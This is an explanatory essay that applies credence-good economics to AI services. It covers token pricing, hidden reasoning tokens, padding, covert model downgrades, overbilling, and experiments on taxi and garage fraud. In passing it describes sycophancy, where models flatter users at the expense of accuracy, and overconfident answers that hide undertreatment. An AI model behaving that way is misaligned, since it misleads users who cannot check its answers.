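# Credence-good incentives in AI services: excess output and hidden limits

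## Credence goods and how AI services are sold

A credence good is a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and which the buyer often cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are the standard examples. Much of what people buy from AI companies also fits this definition. Suppose a tenant asks a commercial language model whether a clause in a lease is enforceable and gets a 1,200-word answer. The tenant cannot tell whether 200 words would have been enough. The model also generated reasoning before answering, which the tenant never sees and the company may charge for. The tenant, who asked because they did not know the law, cannot easily tell whether the answer is right either.

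*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence good" for something a buyer can't judge either by inspecting it or by using it. Phillip Nelson had already described two other classes in 1970. A buyer can judge a search good before paying (a shirt on a rack) and an experience good after using it (a restaurant meal). Darby and Karni gave repair services as their typical credence good. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that the 1973 paper treats unnecessary repairs as the problem when capacity exceeds demand, and charges for work not done as the problem when demand exceeds capacity. Similarly, an AI company may be tempted to produce unnecessary output when its chips are idle, and to charge for work it hasn't done when it is short of chips.

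Some economists also use the term for goods such as low-emission electricity, where buyers know what they want but cannot observe whether they got it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes these goods from the repair-shop case. AI services raise both problems. The tenant does not know how much reasoning the question needs, and a customer who orders a particular model cannot see which model answered.

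### Three kinds of fraud

In *Credence goods in the literature*, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) illustrate the possible frauds with a leaking car cooler. Some leaks need only a new gasket, while others need a new cooler. Undertreatment is providing too little to solve the problem, as when the car needs a new cooler but the mechanic replaces only the gasket, and the leak soon returns. Overtreatment is providing more service than the problem needs, as when he installs a new cooler although a new gasket would have stopped the leak. Overcharging is billing for more than was provided, as when he fits a gasket and bills for a cooler.

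Undertreatment costs money and solves almost nothing. Overtreatment solves the problem but wastes the cost of the unneeded work. Overcharging wastes nothing at first, since it only moves money from customer to mechanic, but customers who fear it put off repairs, pay for several opinions or stop coming. Undertreatment is also easier to detect than the other two, because the car leaks again. After overtreatment or overcharging, the car runs well and the customer has no reason to suspect fraud.

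Dulleck and Kerschbamer open with the everyday advice to have the mechanic put the old part in the trunk. The part proves that he replaced something, and a customer who can read the damage on it may also learn whether the replacement was necessary. Economists call it verifiability when the buyer can check what the seller provided, so the seller can charge only for that. Under liability, the seller must provide service sufficient to solve the buyer's problem or answer for failing to, as with a warranty. Equal mark-ups can also help, because the seller then earns the same profit whichever service he provides and has no reason to recommend the wrong one.

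### What the buyer of an AI service pays for

AI companies mostly meter their product in tokens. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. According to *Pricing* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, one token is roughly 4 characters or 0.75 words of English, though the exact count varies with language and content. The tenant's 1,200 words are therefore about 1,600 tokens. Tokenizers differ between vendors, so two companies with the same price per token can charge different amounts for the same page.

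Many current models also generate reasoning tokens while working towards an answer. Vendors usually bill for these tokens but often do not show them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of one request that asked OpenAI's o4-mini to solve a short algebra problem about a ship. The bill covered 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624, or 89%, were hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a request can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and the company reports the number in the usage data for each response. In 2025 Anthropic told its customers that the billed count would not match the text they saw, because it charged for the full reasoning but displayed a summary.

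Buyers have some control through the effort level, a setting that governs how much reasoning a model does before it answers. OpenAI offers six levels for its GPT-6.1 Terra model, from none to max, and advises starting at medium and going higher if the gain in quality is worth the extra time and tokens. That advice is sensible for someone who can see the gain in quality, but the tenant can't. The setting also gives only partial control, because according to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model determines for each request whether to reason at all, and no level guarantees that it will. The same system determines how much reasoning a request needs and then does it, just as the garage both diagnoses the fault and repairs it.

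Prices per token are public. The standard rates below, in dollars per million tokens, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's general price list and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The Opus and Sonnet prices date from October 2026. Google's prices took effect on December 1, after a half-price promotion.

| Vendor | Model | Input | Output |
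|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 |

In every row, a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads. At $40 per million output tokens, the thousand words the tenant may not have needed cost about 5 cents. Hidden reasoning tokens can add far more. For the same 1,200 words shown to the tenant, the output costs just under 8 cents with 300 reasoning tokens and 86 cents with 20,000.

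Paying per token is one of four payment arrangements, and it makes the buyer bear the cost of a long answer. OpenAI has replaced per-message charges with token rates in eligible enterprise agreements for ChatGPT, its chatbot. Under these agreements, higher effort doesn't change the price per token, but it can raise the total.

Under a flat subscription, the buyer pays a fixed monthly fee, but usage may still be limited. CloudZero, a company that publishes guides to cloud costs, lists Google's 2026 consumer plans at $7.99 to $99.99 per month. Anthropic measures the usage limit on its chat service in tokens, and everything from reading the prompt to reasoning counts toward it, so a subscriber who chooses high effort reaches the limit sooner instead of paying more. Up to that limit, the company bears the cost of each extra token, so it has an incentive to provide less.

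When an AI service sells advertising, the advertiser becomes the paying customer. OpenAI invites businesses to publish and measure ads in ChatGPT, and ad revenue tends to grow with the time and attention users give the service, whether or not answering their questions required it.

The remaining arrangement is outcome-based pricing, in which the seller charges for a result, such as a resolved support request, instead of for tokens or time. The seller then bears the cost of its own wasted effort, and the dispute shifts to what counts as resolved. Token-based pricing sometimes depends on results too, in a limited way. Google Cloud generally charges only for requests that return a success code, and Anthropic does not bill for a web search that ends in an error. These conditions cover only whether the system responded, not how good the response was. Google has also narrowed its condition. Since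 November 13, 2026, it has charged for retrievable output from completions of more than 32,000 tokens even if the request then times out.

### The frauds in AI form

Overtreatment in AI is longer output or more reasoning than the task benefits from. *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 reason by default, so a customer who moves an application from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing it starts paying for reasoning tokens they did not request. This is not evidence of overtreatment, because the extra reasoning may well improve the answers and Amazon discloses the change. Sellers can also have commercial reasons to use fewer tokens. OpenAI says that it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens, and sells the model partly on that basis. A price list can show that a seller has an incentive to pad, but not that padding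 has occurred or that the incentive caused it.

Undertreatment means using a weaker model or less reasoning than the task needs. Wang and colleagues use the term "quality downgrade" for the covert version, in which a vendor promises one standard of service and secretly delivers a cheaper one. A dishonest seller could gain a lot this way. Output from GPT-6.2 Astra lists at $40 per million tokens, while OpenAI's enterprise rate card lists GPT-6 Luna, a small model, at 50 cents, though the difference in the seller's costs may be smaller. Sellers can also substitute models openly. Anthropic routes many queries about cybersecurity and biology from Fable 5.2 to less capable models for safety reasons, and discloses this on its product page. Customers can then apply for different treatment or go elsewhere, although they may still be unable to tell whether the weaker model's answer was good enough.

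Overcharging means reporting more tokens than the model generated, which Wang and colleagues call "quantity inflation". When the reasoning is hidden, the buyer must rely on the seller's count or on outside audits that try to estimate or verify it. A seller who can overcharge without being caught has little reason to overtreat, because it can bill for extra tokens without paying to generate them.

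A garage also sells a diagnosis, and a mechanic can misreport it. The closest equivalent in an AI answer is the model's stated confidence. A tenant who reads "the clause is unenforceable" has reason to stop looking, while one who reads "courts disagree about this, ask a lawyer" has reason to continue. Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When stated confidence exceeds accuracy, the buyer skips the second opinion, and undertreatment stays hidden. Misplaced doubt can lead the buyer to pay for a more expensive model to answer a question that the cheaper one had already answered. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, shifts the diagnosis towards what the buyer hoped to hear.

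The comparison with the mechanic, who knows that the gasket would have been enough, only partly fits AI companies. An AI company knows how many tokens its model generated and which model ran, so the parallel is close for overcharging and covert substitution. But the company usually doesn't know whether a particular answer about a lease is correct. It can measure error rates on tests and run experiments to learn whether shorter answers or less reasoning would serve a given kind of request equally well. A single overconfident answer is therefore better described as an error than as fraud, but a company that has measured the overconfidence and doesn't disclose it is much closer to the mechanic's position.

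### A test in three questions

Whether an AI task is a credence good depends on whether the buyer can judge the need beforehand, judge the quality afterwards, and check the quantity delivered. A buyer who knows the need is hard to overtreat, one who can judge quality is hard to undertreat, and one who can check quantity is hard to overcharge. A buyer who gets a satisfactory result can judge only its quality from that, just as a driver whose car runs after a repair can't tell from that whether it needed a new cooler.

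Automated tests, which are programs that check whether software behaves as intended, give buyers of AI-written code some protection. A failing test exposes undertreatment at once, though tests that cover too little will miss bad code. A developer who doesn't know how much effort a task needs can run it at low effort first and raise the level only if tests fail. A garage customer can't do this, because they can't undo a repair to try a cheaper one. The developer still can't see how much reasoning the model did, so overcharging is the main remaining risk.

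The buyer of a document summary usually knows what they need, such as one page for a meeting. They can also easily check most of the quantity, because they supplied it. Anthropic estimates a 500-kilobyte research paper at 125,000 tokens, which cost 50 cents to read at Claude Opus 5.5 prices, while a 300-word summary costs less than a cent to write, not counting any reasoning. Quality is harder to check, because the buyer has to read the paper to see what the summary leaves out. If they ordered the summary to avoid that reading, checking it would take as much effort as the summary saved.

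A long agent run, in which a model works through many steps with tools and little supervision, is harder for a buyer to judge in nearly every respect. Anthropic's example bill for one hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 comes to 70.5 cents: 25 cents for 50,000 input tokens, 37.5 cents for 15,000 output tokens and 8 cents for running time. The customer can roughly check the running time against a clock, but the rest depends on token counts that the vendor reports. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are other model instances that do parts of the job. Hardly any buyer could say beforehand how many tokens work on that scale should take. Whether the buyer can check quality depends on the output. A buyer can check software that has tests, but may not be able to check a market analysis. If the buyer relies on the agent's own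 account of what it did, the evidence of quality comes from the product being judged.

A patient may be unable to answer any of the three questions about medical advice. Patients do not know how much analysis a symptom calls for. Recovery is little proof that the advice was good, since many complaints pass without treatment, and the harm from a missed diagnosis may take years to appear. If the service is free or flat-rate, no bill shows how much analysis it did.

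A physician who types the same question into the same model is in a different position, because a customer who can perform the diagnosis may have no credence problem at all, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer observe. They cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, in which the average person was a third more likely to have one than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health and in their taste for surgery, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. Similarly, a property lawyer who put the tenant's question to the model could skim the 1,200 words, pick out the 200 that mattered and catch a misstated rule. For the lawyer, the answer is close to an experience good, except that the lawyer can't count the reasoning tokens either.

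## What each way of charging rewards

Most buyers cannot judge an answer the way the property lawyer can, but many can see the seller's prices. If they also have some idea of the seller's costs, they can work out which treatment is more profitable for the seller and expect to be given that one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model assumes that buyers reason this way. Its main result is that, under a short list of conditions, sellers choose prices that leave them no reason to cheat, and buyers get the right treatment without learning what was wrong.

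### The model

Each buyer has either a small problem or a big one. A cheap treatment solves only the small problem, while an expensive treatment solves either one. The buyer knows the odds of having a big problem but not which kind they have. The seller finds out through a diagnosis that is always right. The buyer gets the full value of the treatment if it solves the problem and nothing if it doesn't.

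Sellers post a price for each treatment before they meet any buyers. Buyers compare the prices and either choose a seller or stay away. The chosen seller then diagnoses, treats and charges. It matters that every price is posted before the diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer trace one earlier result, in which every customer gets too much treatment, to sellers who commit in advance only to the price of the basic treatment and quote for the upgrade after the diagnosis.

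The hopeful result requires that all buyers have the same odds of a big problem and value a solution equally. It requires commitment, meaning that a buyer who has received a diagnosis stays with that seller for the treatment. It also requires either verifiability or liability. Finally, it assumes that a seller who earns the same either way acts honestly, and that buyers know what each treatment costs the seller. The 2006 paper calls this last assumption very strong.

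### Prices under each rule

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) assigns values to the model's parameters for a series of market experiments. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, half of all problems are big, and the treatments cost the seller 2 and 6. Four sellers compete for four buyers, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6. Prices are whole numbers, so the lowest profitable price is 1 above cost.

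Suppose neither rule applies. The seller earns most by always providing the cheap treatment and charging the higher of its two prices, and buyers expect this. Because the cheap treatment fails half the time, a visit is worth 5 minus the price on average, and no buyer will pay more than 3. Competition brings the price of either treatment down to 3, and big problems stay unsolved. The seller earns 1 and the buyer gains 2 on average. If a solved problem were worth 9 instead of 10, a visit would give the buyer only 1.5, less than the 1.6 from staying away. The market would then close, even though proper treatment would still be worth far more than it cost.

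When buyers can verify which treatment they received, the seller must charge for the one it provided, so its incentives depend on each treatment's mark-up, the price minus the cost. It will give every buyer the treatment with the larger mark-up. If that is the expensive treatment, the lowest profitable price is 7, which leaves the buyer 3. If it is the cheap one, the buyer gains 2 at a price of 3. With prices of 3 and 7, the mark-up is 1 on both treatments, and the seller has no reason to provide the wrong one. The buyer then pays 5 on average for a guaranteed solution worth 10, a gain of 5. Competition leads to equal mark-ups because a seller with unequal ones would lose its customers to a seller with equal ones.

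Under liability alone, the seller must solve the problem, but the buyer can't see how. The seller provides the cheapest treatment that works and charges the higher price whatever it did. Buyers therefore look only at the higher price, so sellers in effect compete on a single price. The average cost is 4, so this price is 5, and buyers with small problems subsidize buyers with big ones.

| Rule | Price for small, big treatment | Treatment provided | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average profit |
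|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 for everything | Always the cheap one | 2 | 1 |
| Verifiability | 3 and 7 | The right one | 5 | 1 |
| Liability | 5 for everything | The right one | 5 | 1 |

The seller earns a profit of 1 because prices must be whole numbers. In the 2006 version, prices can take any value, and competition would push them down to 2 without a rule, 2 and 6 with verifiability, and 4 with liability.

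When both rules hold, the seller can gain only by overtreating, and even that incentive disappears if the mark-up on the expensive treatment is no larger than on the cheap one. Prices of 4 and 6 would meet this condition. Dulleck and Kerschbamer see something similar in taxi fares. The meter makes the ride verifiable, and paying on arrival works as a form of liability. The fixed starting charge makes many short trips more attractive to the driver than one long detour.

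A monopolist facing identical buyers would also be honest in this model. It would raise both prices by the same amount and keep the gains for itself. Market power does harm when buyers differ, because a monopolist can offer an honest diagnosis at a high price to buyers who probably have small problems, and sell everyone else the expensive treatment at a discount without a serious diagnosis.

A rival could also undercut the single price of 5 by treating only small problems, charging 3 and turning the rest away. The other sellers would be left with big problems that cost 6 to solve. With these numbers, this threatens the single price once a second diagnosis costs the buyer less than 2. Pasting a question into another chatbot takes a minute and costs little or nothing, so commitment is a poor assumption for most single questions to an AI service. It fits a long agent run better, since a new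 vendor would have to start the work again.

### The equal mark-up test on AI prices

Applying the test to an AI service means comparing the vendor's profit on each treatment it could give the same request. Suppose a vendor could answer the tenant's question about the lease with 1,000 output tokens or with 10,000, including reasoning. At $20 per million, the output rate of Claude Opus 5.5, the tenant would pay 2 cents or 20 cents. Vendors do not publish their cost per token, so this example assumes $10 per million and ignores the cost of reading the question. The two answers then cost the vendor 1 cent and 10 cents, leaving mark-ups of 1 cent and 10 cents. The tariff fails the test because the vendor earns 9 cents more on the longer answer.

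The assumed cost changes the size of the gap but not its direction. At $18 per million, the mark-ups would be 0.2 cents and 2 cents. The vendor still earns ten times as much from the longer answer, although the tariff can look neutral because the percentage margin is the same on both.

Other ways of charging for the same two answers give different results. All amounts below are in cents, and the advertising, outcome and request fees are invented for the example.

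| Way of charging | Revenue, short and long answer | Profit, short and long answer | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 per million tokens | 2 and 20 | 1 and 10 | Length |
| Subscription, already paid | 0 and 0 | −1 and −10 | Less work per question |
| Advertising, 3 per visit | 3 and 3 | 2 and −7 | More visits, with little work in each |
| 15 per resolved request, if both count | 15 and 15 | 14 and 5 | The cheapest work that counts as resolved |
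| 3 per request, plus tokens at cost | 4 and 13 | 3 and 3 | Neither answer over the other |

The tariff in the last row passes, and it resembles a taxi fare with a starting charge. But its fee per request rewards splitting one job into several requests, and a buyer who does not know the vendor's costs can't tell whether "tokens at cost" is true. Equal mark-ups also help only if the buyer can check the quantity. Under this tariff, a vendor that generated 1,000 tokens and billed for 10,000 would earn 12 cents instead of 3.

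The example assumes that ten times the tokens cost ten times as much to generate. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, found that costs can rise much more slowly. They ran 106 programming tasks on five model set-ups, generating either one or eight candidate solutions per task. With eight, the service delivered the first that passed its screening tests. For the three set-ups with published prices, they calculated what a customer would pay if every candidate were billed. When the system handled one task at a time, going from one candidate to eight multiplied the bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the cost by only 1.3 to 2.0, because the hardware could generate the eight candidates together. The bill also grew faster than the cost when the system processed tasks in batches. Charging per token may therefore reward extra output more strongly than the example suggests, at least when the extra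 output consists of parallel attempts.

Extra output can also be worth buying. For one of these models, in one run with batches of 16 tasks, generating eight candidates instead of one led to 19 more correct deliveries and 8 more incorrect ones. If mistakes and waiting cost the user nothing, the extra computing is worthwhile when a correct answer is worth more than about 10 cents. If each mistake costs the user $1, that threshold rises to about 52 cents. Above the threshold, a per-token tariff that leads to eight candidates leaves the user and the suppliers better off in total than a fixed price that leads to one. The user pays more for eight candidates, so a correct answer must be worth still more before the user gains. An unequal mark-up therefore shows which option is more profitable for the vendor, but whether that option wastes computing depends on the task.

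### Subscriptions, advertising and outcome fees

A subscription resembles the single price of 5 but usually lacks the liability that makes the single price work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss American health maintenance organizations, which provide medical care for a fixed fee per member. If such an organization must cure its members, the fixed fee gives it a reason to choose the cheapest sufficient treatment. But members have often complained of getting cheap treatment when they needed expensive treatment, and the organizations sought, and sometimes obtained, legal relief from liability. An AI subscriber who gets a weak answer is in a similar position, and their main recourse is to cancel.

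Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, works out how strong the threat of cancellation must be. The vendor has a standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model, and decides which one handles each task. The subscriber pays nothing extra per question but loses time. When an answer fails, the subscriber can ask again or give up. Giving up hurts the vendor because it makes cancellation more likely.

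Suppose the standard model costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds half the time, while the reasoning model costs 10 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. If a subscriber gives up after one failure, using the reasoning model costs the vendor 9 cents more and raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points. That pays only if an abandoned task costs the vendor more than 22.5 cents in lost future revenue. At $20 a month, this is roughly a 1% chance of losing one month's payment. If the subscriber keeps asking until an attempt succeeds, the vendor compares the cost per success, which is 2 cents for the standard model and about 11 cents for the reasoning model. It chooses the standard model even if the reasoning model would have given the subscriber a good answer sooner.

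Mahmood also finds a case where the vendor gains by making its service slower. If an abandoned task costs the vendor less than the cheapest way of completing it (2 cents in this example), the vendor saves money when delays make the subscriber give up. These results describe incentives in a model with a single vendor, where the subscriber knows how the vendor assigns tasks. Real subscribers often don't know this, so they may not realize that a better answer was available for the same fee.

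Many AI companies rent their computing from a cloud provider, and Feng and Stiller show that the rental terms affect whether a flat fee to the user rewards skimping. A company that pays for each hour of computing saves money by doing less, but one that has paid a fixed fee for capacity saves nothing, so it is indifferent to how much it does. A buyer who wants to know what a vendor gains from short answers therefore needs to know who chooses the amount of computing and who pays for it.

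Advertising also rewards the vendor for visits. In the table, a complete answer in one visit loses the vendor 7 cents, while three short answers over three visits earn it 6 cents. This assumes that the user comes back, and someone who gets a useless first answer may go elsewhere. The vendor therefore gains most from answers that are good enough to bring people back but incomplete enough to need another visit. It could also get more visits honestly, by being useful for more things, and no one could tell from revenue figures alone which it was doing.

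An outcome fee comes closest to liability because the vendor earns nothing from a failure, but how close depends on how the contract defines an outcome. If a support request counts as resolved when the customer stops writing, the vendor earns the same 15 cents whether it solved the problem or the customer gave up. The fee can also be too small to pay for hard cases. In the example, the longer answer costs 9 cents more, so the vendor gains from providing it only if it raises the chance of a counted resolution by more than 60 percentage points. An improvement from 50% to 95% would not be enough, even if a solved problem were worth several dollars to the customer.

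### Why competing vendors may still use too much computing

Per-token prices seem to invite a simple correction. If one vendor pads its answers, buyers can move to another. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show that this correction can stop halfway. Test-time compute is the computing a model does while answering, for example by reasoning for longer or by writing several answers and choosing one. In their model, each vendor chooses how much of it to use on a type of task. The buyer's value is the worth of the average answer minus its price, and buyers favor vendors that offer more value. The vendor's payoff, which the paper calls its utility, is

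utility = market share × (price − cost).

More computing always raises the profit per task because the vendor sells each unit above cost. Its effect on market share depends on whether buyers think the improvement is worth the higher price. The vendor therefore has reason to keep adding computing until the profit it would lose from customers who leave outweighs the extra profit from those who stay.

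The paper looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no vendor can gain by changing only its own. If buyers always pick the best value, the vendor that can offer the most value serves the whole market. But it only has to offer more value than any rival could, so it chooses the largest amount of computing that still lets it do so.

The paper's example has two vendors, each with a low and a high setting. Both charge 25% more than their costs, and the buyer values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. Welfare is the buyer's value plus the vendor's profit.

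| Vendor and setting | Accuracy | Cost | Price | Buyer's value | Vendor's profit if chosen | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| First, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Second, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Second, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

The buyer prefers the first vendor at either setting, so that vendor chooses the high setting and earns 25 cents instead of 6.25. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 40 cents to the buyer but cost 75 cents to produce. Compared with the low setting, the buyer loses 53.75 cents and the vendor gains 18.75. The 35-cent difference is wasted, reducing total welfare from $1.15 to $0.80.

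The buyer in this example knows each vendor's accuracy and price, but the rival is so weak that the buyer still pays for computing that isn't worth its cost. If the second vendor could provide its 50% accuracy for 35 cents instead of 50, its offer would be worth 56.25 cents to the buyer, and the first vendor would have to return to the low setting to keep the customer. Buyers who can't measure accuracy are worse off, since they may not notice when a rival's offer becomes better.

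The fixed margin matters as much as the weak rival. Suppose the first vendor could charge whatever it liked for each task. At the low setting, it could charge almost $1.025 before the buyer preferred the rival, earning about 77 cents. At the high setting, it could earn only about 42 cents. It would therefore choose the low setting, like the honest monopolist in the 2006 model. The buyer would pay more, but no computing would be wasted. The price list leads to waste because it ties the vendor's profit to the amount of computing. A vendor can change its token prices, but it can't fit them to each task because a single rate has to cover everything from lease questions to week-long coding jobs.

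To estimate the size of the problem, Artola Velasco and colleagues measured the accuracy and token use of real models and simulated the market around them. In one simulation, nine small models from the Llama and Qwen families competed to solve school mathematics problems. Each vendor could generate up to 64 answers per problem and submit the one that a scoring model preferred. At equilibrium, the best achievable welfare was 19% higher than the actual welfare. The market settled at 16 answers per problem, compared with 2 under the auction that the paper proposes as a remedy.

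The paper's headline figure of up to 19% comes from this kind of market. With three reasoning models in place of the nine older ones, the loss was about 0.6%. Reasoning models are closer to what people buy today, but the researchers could not set their effort level directly. They instead sorted 32 answers to each question by length and treated each fifth as a separate level, which probably covers a narrower range than a vendor could choose from. The 25% margin and the money value of accuracy are assumptions in both markets. The study shows that vendors would have a reason to use too much computing under plausible conditions, but it contains no evidence about what any actual vendor does.

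### What limits the reward for padding

Price competition is weaker than one would expect from the number of vendors. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, and found that demand responds only modestly to price. It also reports that many users pay a premium for quality or stability, while hobbyists are much more sensitive to cost. Paying more for quality is reasonable, but users' willingness to do so lets a vendor with a better model use more computing than the task justifies before its customers leave.

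The price list is an incomplete guide even when several companies run the same openly available model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) repeatedly tested such companies and recorded the cheapest one that met a quality standard for each combination of model and task. Many were close in quality, so choosing the cheapest often worked. But the cheapest company that met the standard changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases between the first two rounds and in 2 of 18 between the next two, although list prices mostly stayed the same. Some companies had become unavailable or limited the number of requests, and in one case a company's quality had fallen below the standard.

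Buyers can do better by measuring the cost per completed task. Suppose one vendor charges $20 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens on a typical task, while another charges $40 and uses 3,000. The second charges twice as much per token but costs 12 cents per task instead of 20. When buyers compare vendors this way, vendors lose market share by padding and can win customers by using fewer tokens, as OpenAI tries to do with GPT-6 Astra. The method suits companies that run thousands of similar tasks and can check the results. It does little for the tenant, who asks about one lease and can't tell whether the answer is right. It also detects only differences between vendors, so it would miss padding if all of them did it equally.

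Vendors who want repeat business have another reason to avoid faults, but mostly those that customers notice. This should protect buyers better against undertreatment than against padding, and a vendor worried about complaints may even prefer to provide too much.

Scarce computing capacity can remove the reward for padding. In the lease example, a vendor with idle chips earns 1 cent from the short answer and 10 cents from the long one. If every chip is busy and other customers are waiting, the capacity that produces one answer of 10,000 tokens could instead produce ten answers of 1,000, and the vendor earns 10 cents either way. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, honesty requires the same mark-up on each treatment when there is spare capacity, and the same profit per unit of capacity when there is none. A per-token price roughly meets the second condition, as does a garage's hourly rate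 when the garage has more work than it can handle. Dulleck and Kerschbamer advise people who can't judge a repair to look for an expert with a long queue.

This protection depends on how closely tokens match the capacity used. Feng and Stiller found that eight candidates brought in about eight times the revenue of one but at most doubled the cost when the system handled one task at a time. If extra attempts also use little additional capacity on a busy system, they can earn more per chip than new customers would. A chip shortage also doesn't prevent overcharging, which requires no chips.

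A shortage of computing capacity increases the reward for skimping on subscribers, because a long answer to a subscriber uses capacity that the vendor could have sold to a token-paying customer for 20 cents. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) argues that congested vendors give customers worse service instead of turning them away, by sending requests to smaller models, cutting the reasoning budget or shortening the text that the model can read. It quotes a 2026 job advertisement in which Anthropic describes itself as "compute-constrained", which is evidence of a shortage but not that vendors respond to it in this way. The paper also points out that dissatisfied users may ask again or leave, so a poor answer saves less than it appears to. At the costs assumed here, though, ten short answers cost the vendor as much as one long one, so repeated questions alone would seldom make skimping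 unprofitable.

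## How sellers behave when buyers cannot check

In the models above, sellers cheat whenever it pays. Field experiments measure how often real sellers cheat. Researchers pose as ordinary customers but know in advance what the right service is, such as the shortest route to a hotel or the repair a car needs. They compare that service with what the seller provides and charges.

### Taxi rides in Athens

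*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports on 348 undercover taxi rides over 16 routes in Athens. In each group of three, the passengers played different roles and took separate taxis from the same stand to the same destination. They left a minute or two apart, so traffic and weather were much the same for all three. Each passenger carried a GPS logger, and the researchers used the recorded route to calculate any detour and the correct fare.

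| Role | What the passenger told the driver | What the driver could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The destination, in Greek | Knows the city and the tariff |
| Greek visitor | The same, and that he did not know the city | Knows only the tariff, which is the same throughout Greece |
| Foreign visitor | The same as the Greek visitor, but in English | Probably knows neither |

*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers took both kinds of visitor on detours about twice as long as those for locals. A 2017 survey by Kerschbamer and Sutter, also called *The Economics of Credence Goods*, puts the detours at about 5% of an average trip of 13 kilometers. The detours cost the passenger less than €1 on average.

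Drivers overcharged 23% of foreign passengers but only 6% of Greek ones, whether or not the Greek passenger knew the city. An inflated bill added about 25%, or €3, to the fare, which averages about 70 cents per ride over all foreign passengers. Passengers who didn't know the route were taken on longer detours, while those who seemed not to know the tariff were overcharged more often. Drivers may also have felt freer to cheat foreigners because they were foreigners, and the experiment can't separate that from the passengers' apparent ignorance of the tariff.

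Published figures for this experiment differ, partly because the sample grew. An early version of the paper (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2011) covered the first 174 rides. It reported that drivers overcharged 19% of English speakers and 7% of Greek speakers, and concluded that they cheated richer-looking passengers more. In the full sample of 348 rides, the gap between foreigners and Greeks remained but the effect of income disappeared.

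Most drivers charged the correct fare, even though they could keep any money they gained by fraud and would probably never see the passenger again. They charged 77% of foreigners correctly. Small detours were more common than incorrect fares. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that about 45% of drivers took at least a short one.

The Athens taxi tariff gave drivers a reason to take detours despite its fixed starting charge, which should favor many short trips over one long one. In July 2010, the starting charge was €1.16 and the daytime rate was €0.66 per kilometer. An extra kilometer used about 10 cents of fuel, so it earned the driver about 56 cents. A driver who took the direct route could collect another starting charge sooner, but only if another passenger was waiting. The starting charge therefore protects passengers much less when drivers have spare capacity. Athens had about 350 taxis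 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 280 in London and 210 in Berlin, and its drivers often queued for a long time.

Trip records from other places are consistent with this, though they can't show what drivers believed about their passengers. *Overtreated By Taxi Drivers* (2025) compares trips from hotels with trips from nearby homes to the same destination at similar times, and finds that the hotel trips were longer and more expensive. *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision* (Tang, 2020) finds that drivers in New York took detours either almost always or almost never. The average detour rate therefore combines honest and dishonest drivers, and is a poor guide to how any one driver behaves.

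### Garages and dentists

A taxi driver knows the way, so a long detour is unlikely to be an honest mistake. Honest mistakes are much more likely in car repair and medicine. The economist Henry Schneider loosened the battery cable of his used Subaru, drained some of its coolant and took it to 40 garages. He told each garage that the car had sometimes failed to start and asked for a thorough inspection. *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) reports that only 27 garages told him about the loose cable and 11 mentioned the low coolant, which can ruin an engine. Ten recommended expensive repairs that were plainly unnecessary, such as a new battery or starter motor. About 20% of the garages earned a passing grade, according to a column by David Leonhardt quoted in *Problem LXVII in the Marketization of Health Care*.

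Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite Schneider's 2012 paper as finding that more than half of the repairs in the undercover visits were unnecessary. That is a share of repairs, whereas the ten in 40 is a share of garages, so the two rates are not directly comparable, even though the first looks much higher.

Greed explains the unnecessary starter motors better than it explains the missed faults. A garage that overlooks low coolant loses a chance to sell a repair, which suggests carelessness or incompetence. Schneider acknowledged that he could not rule out incompetence as a cause of either undertreatment or overtreatment. An overly cautious mechanic might also replace a working part to prevent a future breakdown.

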